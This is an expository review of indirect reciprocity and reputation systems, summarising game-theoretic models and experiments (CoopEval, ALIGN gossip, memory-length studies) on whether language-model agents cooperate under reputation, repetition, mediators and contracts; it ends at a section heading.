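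| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Defectors judged good | Rule's share of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad | 7.5% | 30.0% |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad | 10.1% | 89.1% |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good | 30.8% | 0.5% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | 30.9% | 0.1% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 42.3% | 0.5% |
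| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| L7, staying | good | bad | bad | 5.0% | 24.4% |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad | 0.0% | 50.0% |

L3 to L6 almost disappeared. Under all four, a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient becomes good, so defectors who refuse to help one another appear to be punishing defection. The more defectors there are, the more often they gain good reputations this way. Under stern judging, players considered about half of every group good, so their opinions were no better than chance.

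L8 does not reward defectors for refusing one another, but its players eventually considered everyone bad and stopped helping, so its 50% share brought no cooperation. L1 and L7 supported cooperation only some of the time. Under these rules, a good donor can help a bad recipient without losing reputation, so players who always help could spread, and defectors then exploited them. Consistent standing did much better because a good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad, which discourages indiscriminate help.

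Even with consistent standing, the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%. When everyone used the rule and saw every encounter, cooperation still fell below 70% once the error rate passed 5%. If *b* was between 1.5 and 5 times *c*, a player who departed from the rule only by disapproving when good donors refused bad recipients could also invade the population.

Players in this model never tell each other what they have seen. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that rules that fail under these conditions might sustain full cooperation if people shared and discussed their observations.

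Pires and Santos study a different remedy, adding an artificial agent whose strategy never changes. Players in their model meet this agent with a fixed probability and otherwise meet each other. They judge one another by the act and the recipient's reputation, but judge the artificial agent only by its acts. Pires and Santos base this difference on research into how people judge machines.

Almost every player therefore sees an artificial agent that always helps as good. If each player independently has a 5% chance of misjudging it, two players agree about it roughly 90% of the time, compared with half the time if their opinions were random. They will then usually agree that someone who refused to help it was in the wrong. Similarly, players can agree that an agent that never helps is bad, and under simple standing or stern judging they can refuse to help it without losing their good reputations.

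In the model, a small share of encounters with the artificial agent was enough to increase cooperation under most of the rules that Pires and Santos studied. These encounters also helped players tell cooperators from defectors. However, no people took part, so it is not known whether people would adapt in the same way. The model also assumes that all copies of the artificial agent share the same opinions, for example through a common database. This brings back some of the central coordination that private judgment lacks, and it means that every copy shares any mistaken opinion of someone.

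### When a list of acts is enough

Communities can avoid some of these problems by using simpler records. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, study a very large population whose members meet at random, play the prisoner's dilemma and see only each other's records. The table summarises their results when players stay in the population for a long time and recording errors are rare.

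| Type of record | What determines a player's record | When it can support cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | The player's own acts | When the payoffs meet certain conditions, or players can punish without profiting from it |
| Second-order | The player's own acts and what each partner did in the same encounter | In any prisoner's dilemma, if both players act at once |
| Interdependent | The acts of both players and the partner's record | In any prisoner's dilemma, whichever player acts first |

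These terms are not standard. Hilbe and colleagues call simple standing a second-order rule because it uses the recipient's reputation, but in this classification its records are interdependent.

With second-order records, players in good standing can cooperate with each other and defect against anyone in bad standing. A player who punishes a defector has a mutual defection on record, while a cheat has a defection against a cooperator, so only the cheat needs to lose good standing. Anyone reading the record can tell punishment from cheating by what the partner did in that encounter, without investigating the partner's history.

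This works only if both players act before seeing what the other has done. In the one-sided donation game, the recipient does nothing that could explain a refusal, so observers need to know the recipient's reputation.

First-order records omit the partner's act. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, defecting gains 1 point whether the partner cooperates or defects, and it harms the player's record equally in both cases. A player who gains by cooperating with a cooperator therefore also gains by cooperating with a defector, so nobody punishes defectors. A bad record then does its holder no harm, so everyone defects. Clark and colleagues prove that universal defection is the only equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by choosing differently. The same is true whenever two players decide simultaneously whether to donate to each other, because giving lowers the giver's payoff by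 *c* whatever the other does.

Suppose that cheating a cooperator earns 2.5 points instead of 3, and the other payoffs stay the same. Defecting then gains a player half a point against a cooperator and a full point against a defector. If another defection on the record reduces a player's gains from future cooperation by 0.75 points, players will cooperate with cooperators and still be willing to punish defectors. Nearly everyone can then cooperate, even though the record contains only each player's own acts.

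More generally, let *g* be the gain from defecting against a cooperator and *l* the gain from defecting against a defector, both measured in units of the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is 1 point here. First-order records can support nearly full cooperation if *g* < 1 and *l* > *g*, or if *l* > *g* + *g*². Otherwise everyone defects, at least if recording is noisy and partners never settle for an outcome when another equilibrium of their encounter would be better for both. As an example of *l* being larger than *g*, Clark and colleagues give animals that mob a predator, where joining in is much less dangerous when others do the same.

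A running count of defections is easier to keep than a full list of acts, but it supports less cooperation. In *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, two players cooperate if both have fewer than a fixed number of recorded defections. Errors gradually raise even an honest player's count, so if the limit is too low, most long-lived players end up with bad records. If it is too high, players with clean records can defect for a long time before they reach it. With long lives and rare errors, this system can support cooperation only when *g* < *l*/(1 + *l*), and the share of cooperators is then at most *l*/(1 + *l*). When *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 2.5, for example, the maximum share is 71%.

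First-order records are much more useful when players can walk away. Suppose either player can call off the encounter, leaving both with less than they would get from mutual cooperation. Nobody would gain by walking away from a cooperator, so walking away doesn't need to count against a player's record. Players can then avoid defectors without looking like defectors themselves.

Choosing partners also helped agents cooperate in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026). Thirty agents learned from their own payoffs whom to play with and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent remembered only the last act it had seen from each of the others, and the agents shared no rule for judging those acts. Well under half of the games ended in mutual cooperation when agents could observe only their own games, but the share eventually rose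 above 90% when one randomly chosen agent also watched each game.

In this experiment, defecting gained the same amount whatever the partner did, which is the case where first-order records fail in Clark and colleagues' model. But the agents could seek out cooperators, and the group was small enough for them to meet repeatedly and retaliate directly. The observers also never misreported what they saw.

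### Facts, verdicts and a shared rule

A value-neutral record is useful when its readers have different values. For example, one buyer may avoid any supplier that has broken a contract, while another may not mind if the supplier withheld a delivery because the customer never paid. Both can use a record of deliveries and payments, but a label such as "unreliable" is useful only to readers who share the labeller's standards. People and machines may also be judged by different standards, as in Pires and Santos's model, and readers can apply either set to a record of facts.

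A shared record of facts also prevents some disagreements. In Hilbe and colleagues' model, opinions diverge because players misperceive acts, miss them or already disagree about the players involved. If everyone reads the same complete log, starts with the same opinions and applies the same rule, they all reach the same verdicts. An incorrect entry may damage an innocent player's reputation, but everyone then shares the same mistaken opinion, so others can refuse to cooperate with that player without seeming to act unfairly.

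Shared verdicts would also keep people's opinions in agreement, and they are easier to use than value-neutral records. The law merchant's judge, for example, only had to publish a list of unpaid judgments. Value-neutral records are therefore most advantageous where people don't accept the same judge or the same standards.

The main objection to value-neutral records is that a bare list of refusals makes Ada, who punished a defector, look as bad as Dee. A neutral record can avoid this problem if it names the recipient of each act and lists the recipient's earlier acts. A reader can then tell Ada from Dee without anyone labeling Ada's refusal as justified.

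How much history readers need depends on the rule they apply. Under simple standing, a player whose last act was to help is good, so the reader needs only that entry. If the last act was a refusal, the player's reputation is the opposite of the recipient's at the time, so the reader has to look up the recipient's previous act, and so on until they find an act of help. If nine in ten acts are help, independently of one another, the reader needs only about 1.1 entries on average.

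Under stern judging, readers need the recipient's reputation even when the donor helped, so they have to follow the chain of earlier reputations back to the beginning of the log. A single wrong entry in that chain reverses the final verdict. Consistent standing, which did best under private judgment, also requires the donor's previous reputation, so readers may have to trace two histories at each step. Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models benefit from these longer histories.

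Even with a complete log, readers can disagree about who is good if they use different rules. After Ada refuses Dee, a reader who uses image scoring considers Ada bad, while one who uses simple standing considers her good. If Ben uses image scoring and refuses Ada, readers who use simple standing will consider Ben bad. Disagreement can therefore spread even if the log has no errors. A community that relies on value-neutral records needs a common rule for interpreting them, or at least to know which rules its members use. Members can learn some of this through conversation. Zhu and colleagues compared bare signals with spoken judgments among language-model agents.

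A newcomer may have to work out the rule from experience, which is hard because an act's consequences are indirect. Helping a stranger lowers an agent's payoff now and raises it later only if an observer approves and a later donor responds to that approval. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning from these delayed effects. The learning agent watches the others' public behaviour and builds a mathematical model of how they judge and act. It then uses the model to calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its reputation, then other players' later decisions, and finally its own payoff.

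The researchers tested the agent in populations that followed versions of simple standing or stern judging. Donors chose how much to give, and recipients then added a number between 0 and 1 to the donor's record. The agent wasn't told what the numbers meant, and its only reward was its payoffs in the game. It learned to adjust its donations to the recipient's record and to rate other donors, achieving 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. Four standard or reputation-based learning methods settled on giving the same amount or sending the same signal regardless of circumstances.

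The agent was joining a population that already had a working rule, so the experiment doesn't show that a group of selfish learners could develop one together. Lin and colleagues point to work by Anastassacos and colleagues (2021), in which learning agents with public reputations began to cooperate only when the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra reward that depended on their own behaviour.

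## CoopEval: reputation compared with repetition, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to find out which arrangements get selfish language models to cooperate. The benchmark varies the arrangement while keeping the games and models fixed. Players meet once, meet the same partners repeatedly, see a stranger's record, hand their move to a mediator, or sign a contract. Reputation did worse than repetition, mediators and contracts, even though the record was accurate and free to the players.

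### The games and the players

Two of the four games are the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game, with the payoffs used so far. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both get that price. Otherwise the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. If both name 5, either could gain 1 by dropping to 4. Undercutting gains the same amount when both name 4 or 3, so sellers who follow this reasoning both end up at 2.

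In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money while a trustee decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the trustee shares, both get 10. A trustee who keeps the returns gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing. A selfish trustee therefore keeps them, so an investor who expects this doesn't invest, and both get 4.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). Tewolde and colleagues prompted each model to maximise its own total points and gave the actions neutral codes such as A0 and A1. They ran each combination three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

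For repetition and reputation, the researchers told players in the prompt that there was an 80% chance of another round, and showed them the last three rounds. Every run actually lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers weighted later rounds less to reflect the chance of reaching them. Players kept the same partners under repetition, but met new partners at random each round under reputation, where every player had a fixed number so that others could recognise it.

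The plain version of the reputation record listed a partner's recent encounters, including what the other side had done. The fuller version added the earlier encounters of those former partners, then of their partners, back to the same three-round limit. This let a player check whether a partner who had defected was punishing another defector. The game's software wrote both records, so players didn't have to report anything and couldn't lie, delete an entry or come back under a new number.

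### How a mediator or a contract changes the game

A mediator is a third party to which players may hand over their move, under rules known in advance. Suppose that a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A player then gets these points:

| Player's choice | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
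|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the partner delegates too. Two selfish agents can therefore get a payoff of 2 each in a single round without knowing anything about each other's past.

A contract attaches a payment to each action and takes effect only if every player signs it. Suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, cooperating brings 2 points and defecting brings 1, down from 3 without the contract. Against a defector, cooperating also brings 2, because the defector pays, and defecting brings 1, because the two payments cancel out.

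In CoopEval, the models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all players voted, and the game used the proposal with the most approvals. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. In the other two games, the share was about 22 percentage points lower. Contracts were better designed in the public goods game, where 94% made cooperating at least as good as free-riding whatever the others did. A group needs only one sound proposal, as long as its members recognise it and vote for it.

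Mediators and contracts still depend on monitoring. A mediator must see who has delegated and then follow its announced rule. A contract needs someone to observe each action and collect the payment, which the law merchant's judge could not do once a trader had left the fair. CoopEval's software did all of this without error and at no charge.

### What the theorem promises

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can support cooperation in any game with an equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other outcome. Players can reach the better outcome in equilibrium if they have a suitable mediator or contract. They can also reach it under repetition or with the fuller reputation record, if another round is likely enough. The cooperative equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means each player's strategy is still a best reply after someone has broken the rules, so players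 would want to carry out their threats.

The proof adapts grim trigger to each arrangement, with the worse equilibrium as the punishment. Repetition works as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. With the fuller record, a player who defects against someone in good standing permanently loses their own good standing, and everyone defects against players in bad standing. With a mediator, if a player refuses to delegate, the mediator plays the worse equilibrium on behalf of those who did. With a contract, each cooperator collects from every other player a payment larger than any gain from defecting. If the players don't adopt that contract, they fall back on the worse equilibrium.

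For the plain record, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which does not require the threats that sustain it to be credible. In their proof, players defect if the visible history contains anything other than full cooperation. Punishing a defector therefore damages the punisher's own record, so a selfish player might prefer not to punish. Clark and colleagues' results for the prisoner's dilemma are more encouraging, because a record that also shows the partner's action lets other players recognise punishment.

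When the history is limited to three rounds, as in the experiments, repetition and the fuller record also have only this weaker guarantee. Three rounds of punishment are still enough to outweigh the gain from defecting in all four games. When δ = 0.8, a defector loses at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95 times the loss from one round of mutual defection. The margin is smallest for the trustee, who gains 10 by keeping the returns and then loses at least 11.7.

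### The scores

Tewolde and colleagues put the games on a common scale, where 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the average payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores below for individual games are average payoffs rescaled in the same way.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
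| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Plain reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the traveler's dilemma, players who could see a reputation record did no better than players with no mechanism. Reputation's best result was 0.67 in the trust game, but that average shows only how often investors invested. The two players' points add up to 20 whenever the investor invests and to 8 otherwise, so the average would be just as high if every trustee kept the money.

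Most of the shortfall in the mediator scores came from two models that often failed to delegate. GPT-4o averaged 0.24 and Qwen3-30B 0.58, while the other four set-ups averaged between 0.76 and 0.87.

Contracts produced the most cooperation but sometimes divided the gains unevenly. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had kept their money, though its result varied greatly between runs. Payments between players cancel out in the group average, so the high score for contracts does not reflect such losses.

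### Selection for better-scoring models

Owners will probably use models more if they earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this over 1,000 steps, starting with equal numbers of each model and letting the better-scoring ones become more common. Without any arrangement, selection drove out GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the average score fell to 0.02. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99.

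Selection removed the models that handled an arrangement badly, and those that remained cooperated with each other, though none of them had learned anything. In the repeated public goods game, for example, selection alone raised the score from 0.33 to 0.99. The low initial score therefore came largely from mixing models that didn't work well together.

Tewolde and colleagues could not run the same calculation for reputation. The calculation needs a fixed payoff for every combination of models to work out how each model would do as the mix changes. Under reputation, the payoff when Claude meets GPT-5.2, for example, depends on whom each has met before and how those encounters went. Researchers would have to run new games for each mix of models.

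This leaves an important gap in the comparison. Selection raised repetition's score by 0.40, and reputation might also do much better among compatible models. It may even gain more than repetition, because a few defectors can disrupt cooperation for everyone when partners keep changing, while two cooperators who always play each other are safe from defectors elsewhere.

### Why reputation did badly

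Part of the problem with reputation arose in the first round, before players had any record to read. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini set-ups defected between 50% and 100% of the time under reputation. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often defected in the first round of these games under repetition, so for them the problem was not specific to reputation. But reputation gives players less chance to repair a bad start, because the victim moves on and the next partner is a stranger who sees the defection on record.

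In later rounds, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Tewolde and colleagues take this as a sign that the models weren't reciprocating. But the difference could also come from a general decline in cooperation as players met defectors, because players have no history only in the first round.

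The models' written reasoning supports the first reading. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons models gave for their choices. Uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies appeared in 58% of the explanations under reputation, far more often than under the other arrangements. Reciprocity appeared occasionally under repetition but not under reputation.

The fuller record might have been expected to reduce this uncertainty, but it scored lower than the plain one. Tewolde and colleagues also varied the number of visible rounds and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, with these results:

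| Visible rounds | Chance of another round | Plain reputation | Fuller reputation | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.85 |

Reputation worked best with a shorter history or a lower chance of another round, but the evidence for both trends is weak. The second trend is also the opposite of what theory predicts, since a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Four visible rounds were no worse than three, and the fuller record beat the plain one in two of the five settings. With the fuller record, Gemini without reasoning scored 0.89 with two visible rounds, 0.09 with three and 0.80 with four. With only three runs per combination, such swings are more likely due to chance than to the length of the history. The gap between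 reputation and repetition is much more reliable, because it is large in every row.

The format of the record may explain some of that gap. The fuller record is a nested list, and one encounter appears four times in Tewolde and colleagues' sample prompt. Tewolde suggests that arrangements differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what has changed and decide well in response. Under a contract, a player sees the new payoffs directly, while a player using reputation has to interpret other players' histories and guess how future partners will interpret its own history.

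The models could use these records in another game CoopEval tested, the stag hunt, where cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator. Players with reputation records averaged about 4.9 points out of 5, more than with any other arrangement and well above the 3.7 they got with none. Reputation failed in games where players had to give up an immediate gain and rely on strangers to reward them for it.

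The models had a value-neutral record but no shared rule for using it to decide whom to reward, and no way to agree on one. A player who punished a defector therefore couldn't know whether the next partner would approve. Tewolde names this as a possible reason for the poor result and cautions that CoopEval compares particular implementations, not reputation or contracts in general. An obvious test is to add a sentence to the prompt stating a rule such as simple standing. Another option is to let agents gossip about each other, which gave Zhu and colleagues better results.

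### Longer histories and training

Studies of repeated games provide stronger evidence that long histories can reduce cooperation, although the partners stay the same. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see, from none to 80. Cooperation fell as the history grew in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21% when it saw 80. Most models also did badly with no history, so a short memory was often best.

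To separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content, the researchers kept 80 rounds on display in a trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. This restored much of the cooperation in all five models, so the length of the prompt was not the main cause of the drop. A sensible player would also cooperate more with a partner who appeared to have cooperated 78 times, so the result doesn't prove that the models were reading their histories badly. It does suggest that short memories help because players who see only two rounds soon lose sight of an old defection and can start again without having to decide to forgive.

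Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked in *Coopshift* whether training makes this worse. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and often train it further on people's preferences or other rewards. The researchers compared models from these three stages in seven families of small open models, 21 in all. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds and saw either the last two rounds or the last forty.

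Across six games with two actions each, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 points after the final stage. All 14 further-trained models cooperated less with the longer history, while five of the seven base models cooperated more. The increase from 8 to 11 points could be due to chance.

However, the base models may not be better at forgiving. In a three-player donation game with forty visible rounds, they gave about 54% of the time, compared with 9% to 16% for models from later training stages. But they gave just as often whether the others gained 1.1 or 2.4 times what the donor gave up. Models that respond so little to the payoffs may not respond much to the history either.

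In a separate test, the researchers asked the further-trained models for a single decision, either showing or hiding real records from earlier public goods games. When the prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, seeing the records lowered contributions by 16 points after fine-tuning and 22 points after the final stage. When the prompt said this was the last round, seeing them still lowered contributions, by an average of 16 and 12 points respectively, even though a selfish player should then keep the money whatever the records show. The models seem to have reacted to past behaviour instead of working out what it implied for the future, although results varied widely between families and hiding the records also shortened the prompt.

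### Ready-made reputations and newer models

Models do respond to a partner's reputation when someone else has already worked it out. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play twenty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Before play began, each model's partner was described as cooperative, competitive or unknown, supposedly based on a questionnaire. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated 58.5% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 33.4% with those described as competitive. In a second study, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 also relied mainly on the partner's reputation and actual play.

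These experiments make it less likely that models ignore reputation altogether, and they support the view that CoopEval's histories were hard to interpret. But the researchers supplied the reputations and the partners followed scripts, so the results don't show that a group of models could keep cooperating when, as in CoopEval, each choice changes the record the next partner reads.

Simple scores that carry little information can also influence models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), nine models were told how similar their partner was to them before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity, but Tewolde notes that it made little difference to cooperation whether the score came from meaningful tests or random controls. Some models cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. If models treat reputation scores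 the same way, a false score could change their behaviour as much as a true one.

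## Gossip among language-model agents in place of a central record

In CoopEval, the game's software accurately recorded every move. In many real dealings, only the two parties know what happened, so a record exists only if they report on each other. Zhu and colleagues used a system called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network) to test whether selfish language models will make such reports and act on them.

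### Who acts, who witnesses and who hears

Every encounter in ALIGN has an actor who makes a choice, a witness who sees it, and an audience of all the other agents. In the donation game, the donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness. The donor can give up 1 unit so that the recipient gets 5, or refuse. The recipient then posts a short public message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining (mildly disappointed) or critical (harsh). Posting is free, and every agent can read all the messages in a permanent log.

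Agents also remember their own encounters, and after each one they write a reflection on how to earn more. The prompt tells them to care only about their own payoff and sets the discount factor at 0.99. It doesn't tell them to cooperate, but it warns donors that the recipient's message may affect how others treat them later.

Each run had nine agents and 36 encounters, one for each possible pair. The agents alternated between donor and recipient, so each decided only four times whether to give. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models and ran each condition five times. They stopped the games described as endless after the 36th encounter, without warning the agents.

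### What gossip can do in theory

Zhu and colleagues' propositions concern selfish donors who never meet the same partner twice. In an endless game, giving can be an equilibrium if δ ≥ *c*/*b*, whether everyone sees each act or hears of it only from the recipient. Giving can't be an equilibrium if the game has a known end, or if only the donor and recipient ever learn what the donor did.

To derive the condition, suppose that donors help anyone whom no message has accused of defecting. An agent who always gives pays *c* as a donor, receives *b* as a recipient in the next round, and so on. Starting from a round as donor, this is worth

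−*c* + δ*b* − δ²*c* + δ³*b* − … = (δ*b* − *c*)(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …) = (δ*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ²).

A donor who refuses gets 0 now and, once the recipient reports the refusal, 0 in every later round. Giving is therefore at least as good as refusing when δ*b* ≥ *c*, or δ ≥ *c*/*b*. With ALIGN's payoffs, the threshold for δ is 0.2.

Simulated learners face almost the same condition. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that each of the leading eight strategies can be stable if δ exceeds *c*/*b* and agents nearly always see one another's reputations. In those simulations, the rule for judging donors was fixed in advance.

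The proof for gossip has a gap in how it handles punishment. In Zhu and colleagues' strategy, donors refuse anyone accused of defecting, and recipients truthfully report every refusal. A donor who refuses a known defector therefore gets a bad report too and loses all future help. That donor would do better to help and lose *c* but keep a good name, so the threat to refuse defectors isn't credible. Ada has the same problem under image scoring, and the solution from simple standing applies here too. Recipients should report a refusal as a defection only if they were in good standing themselves. Agents can make that distinction in free-text messages by explaining why a donor refused.

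In this equilibrium, witnesses also neither gain nor lose by lying, because their future payoffs depend only on what others say about them. A small fee for posting, or a small payment for silence, would give them a reason not to report. ALIGN avoids this problem by making messages free and asking every recipient to post one.

### When some defections go unreported

Gossip doesn't need to catch every defection. Let *r* be the chance that a defection is reported, and suppose that one report leads to permanent exclusion. An agent who still has a good name can expect the following from the next round on:

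*W* = δ*b* − δ²*c* + δ³*b* − … = δ(*b* − δ*c*)/(1 − δ²).

Defecting saves *c* and loses *W* with probability *r*. Giving is at least as good if *rW* ≥ *c*, or

*r* ≥ *c*(1 − δ²)/[δ(*b* − δ*c*)].

Suppose the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, a good reputation is worth about 4.9 units, and recipients must report at least 20% of defections. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth 1.67 units, and they must report at least 60%. The same calculation applies if witnesses see every act but sometimes stay silent, or if they report everything they see but sometimes miss an act.

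False accusations do more damage. If recipients also wrongly accuse 5% of donors who gave, the required reporting rate at a discount factor of 0.8 rises from 20% to 27%, even if all future partners are in good standing. Many soon wouldn't be, because only 36% of honest donors would get through twenty donations without a false report. A community with unreliable witnesses therefore needs a way to readmit agents it has excluded.

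ALIGN's own settings require much less reporting. With a benefit of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99, a good reputation is worth about 200 units, so in theory recipients need to report only one defection in 200. This may help explain why cooperation persisted despite inconsistent gossip. In a prisoner's dilemma version of the game, only 42.6% of the reasoning models' messages about defection, and 38.2% of the chat models', had one of the three negative tones.

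### What the models did

The table shows the percentage of donors who gave. The discount factor is 0.99 unless the heading shows a different value. Zhu and colleagues classify the first four models as chat models and the last four as reasoning models.

| Model | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.1 | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
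| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 90 | 27 | 0 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 1 | 24 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 62 | 50 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 65 | 52 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 36 | 4 | 0 |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model, from an average of about 6% to 86%. The discount factors of 0.5 and 0.1 lie on either side of the threshold of 0.2. They therefore provide a test that CoopEval's repeated prisoner's dilemma did not, because cooperation there was an equilibrium at every value. Three of the four reasoning models almost stopped giving at 0.1, as the theory predicts for selfish players. DeepSeek Reasoner's written explanation was that the immediate saving outweighed the expected damage to its reputation. Kimi-K2 still gave about half the time.

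GPT-4o mini's generosity has little to do with incentives. It nearly always gave, even when future payoffs counted for almost nothing or the game had a known end. In the prisoner's dilemma version with a known last round, adding gossip raised its cooperation from 23% to 84%, although a selfish player should have defected with or without gossip. Being watched may be enough to change its behaviour. Lin and colleagues cite a similar result in people from Fehr and Sutter, who let a third party observe a trust game and send a message about the trustee. Trust and trustworthiness rose, but a substantial part of the increase came simply from being observed.

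The results were less consistent in the other games. In the endless version of the prisoner's dilemma, with five agents, DeepSeek Reasoner cooperated every time with gossip, but LLaMA 4 Maverick did so only 17% of the time and Gemini 23%. In an investment game, DeepSeek Reasoner invested nothing without gossip and 70% of what it had with gossip, while Kimi-K2 invested nothing either way.

Zhu and colleagues also built a market in which six sellers chose the quality of their goods and six buyers posted reviews. With DeepSeek Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%, and buyers ordered the more expensive customised product 95% of the time, up from 8%. With GPT-4o mini, only 13% of goods were high quality even with reviews, and nobody bought the customised product.

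Reputation looks much stronger in ALIGN than in CoopEval, where Tewolde found that it lagged behind contracts and mediators, but the stakes were very different. A defector in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma gained 1 point and risked losing at most about 4 points of future cooperation, while a donor who refused to give in ALIGN's donation game saved 1 unit and risked losing about 200. Models might also find gossip easier to interpret than a nested list of past moves. A fair comparison would give the same models both kinds of record at the same stakes.

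### Words, binary signals and self-reports

Zhu and colleagues replaced each message with a single digit, 1 or 0, to test whether the wording of gossip matters. In one condition, all agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. In the other, they had no shared convention. A separate experiment kept the recipients' messages but also let donors post true or false reports about their own behaviour. The table gives the percentage of donors who gave in the endless game.

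| Model | Full gossip | Digits, shared convention | Digits, no convention | Gossip plus self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 | 100 | 87 | 73 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94 | 81 | 10 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 47 | 26 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 99 | 20 | 94 |
| Kimi-K2 | 73 | 56 | 3 | 22 |
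| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 36 | 19 | 0 |
| **Average** | 86 | 77 | 43 | 58 |

Without a convention, cooperation fell by half. The digits o4-mini agents sent could still have carried accurate information. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, an o4-mini recipient sent 0 after a defection as a deterrent. The donor had defected because it saw no reason to expect others to read the digits that way. Agents therefore need to know how others will interpret a signal, even when every sender means the same thing by it.

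Zhu and colleagues have weaker evidence for their conclusion that digits can't fully replace open-ended gossip, even with a convention. Four models did worse with agreed digits than with words, but with five runs per condition, none of the four differences is much larger than its standard error. Three other models did slightly better with digits. Most of the benefit of words may come from their existing conventions, since models have already learned from their training data that "criticism" reflects badly on the person criticised. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on what the models learned in training.

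Some results also changed a lot when the researchers altered other parts of the prompt. When they removed the advice on how to reason about equilibria, Gemini's cooperation rose from 60% to 91% and LLaMA's fell from 94% to 58%. Without the reflection step, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped cooperating altogether, while the other six models gave at least 97% of the time. Neither change had much effect on DeepSeek Reasoner or o4-mini, which Zhu and colleagues describe as strong reasoning models.

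### Silent defectors and liars

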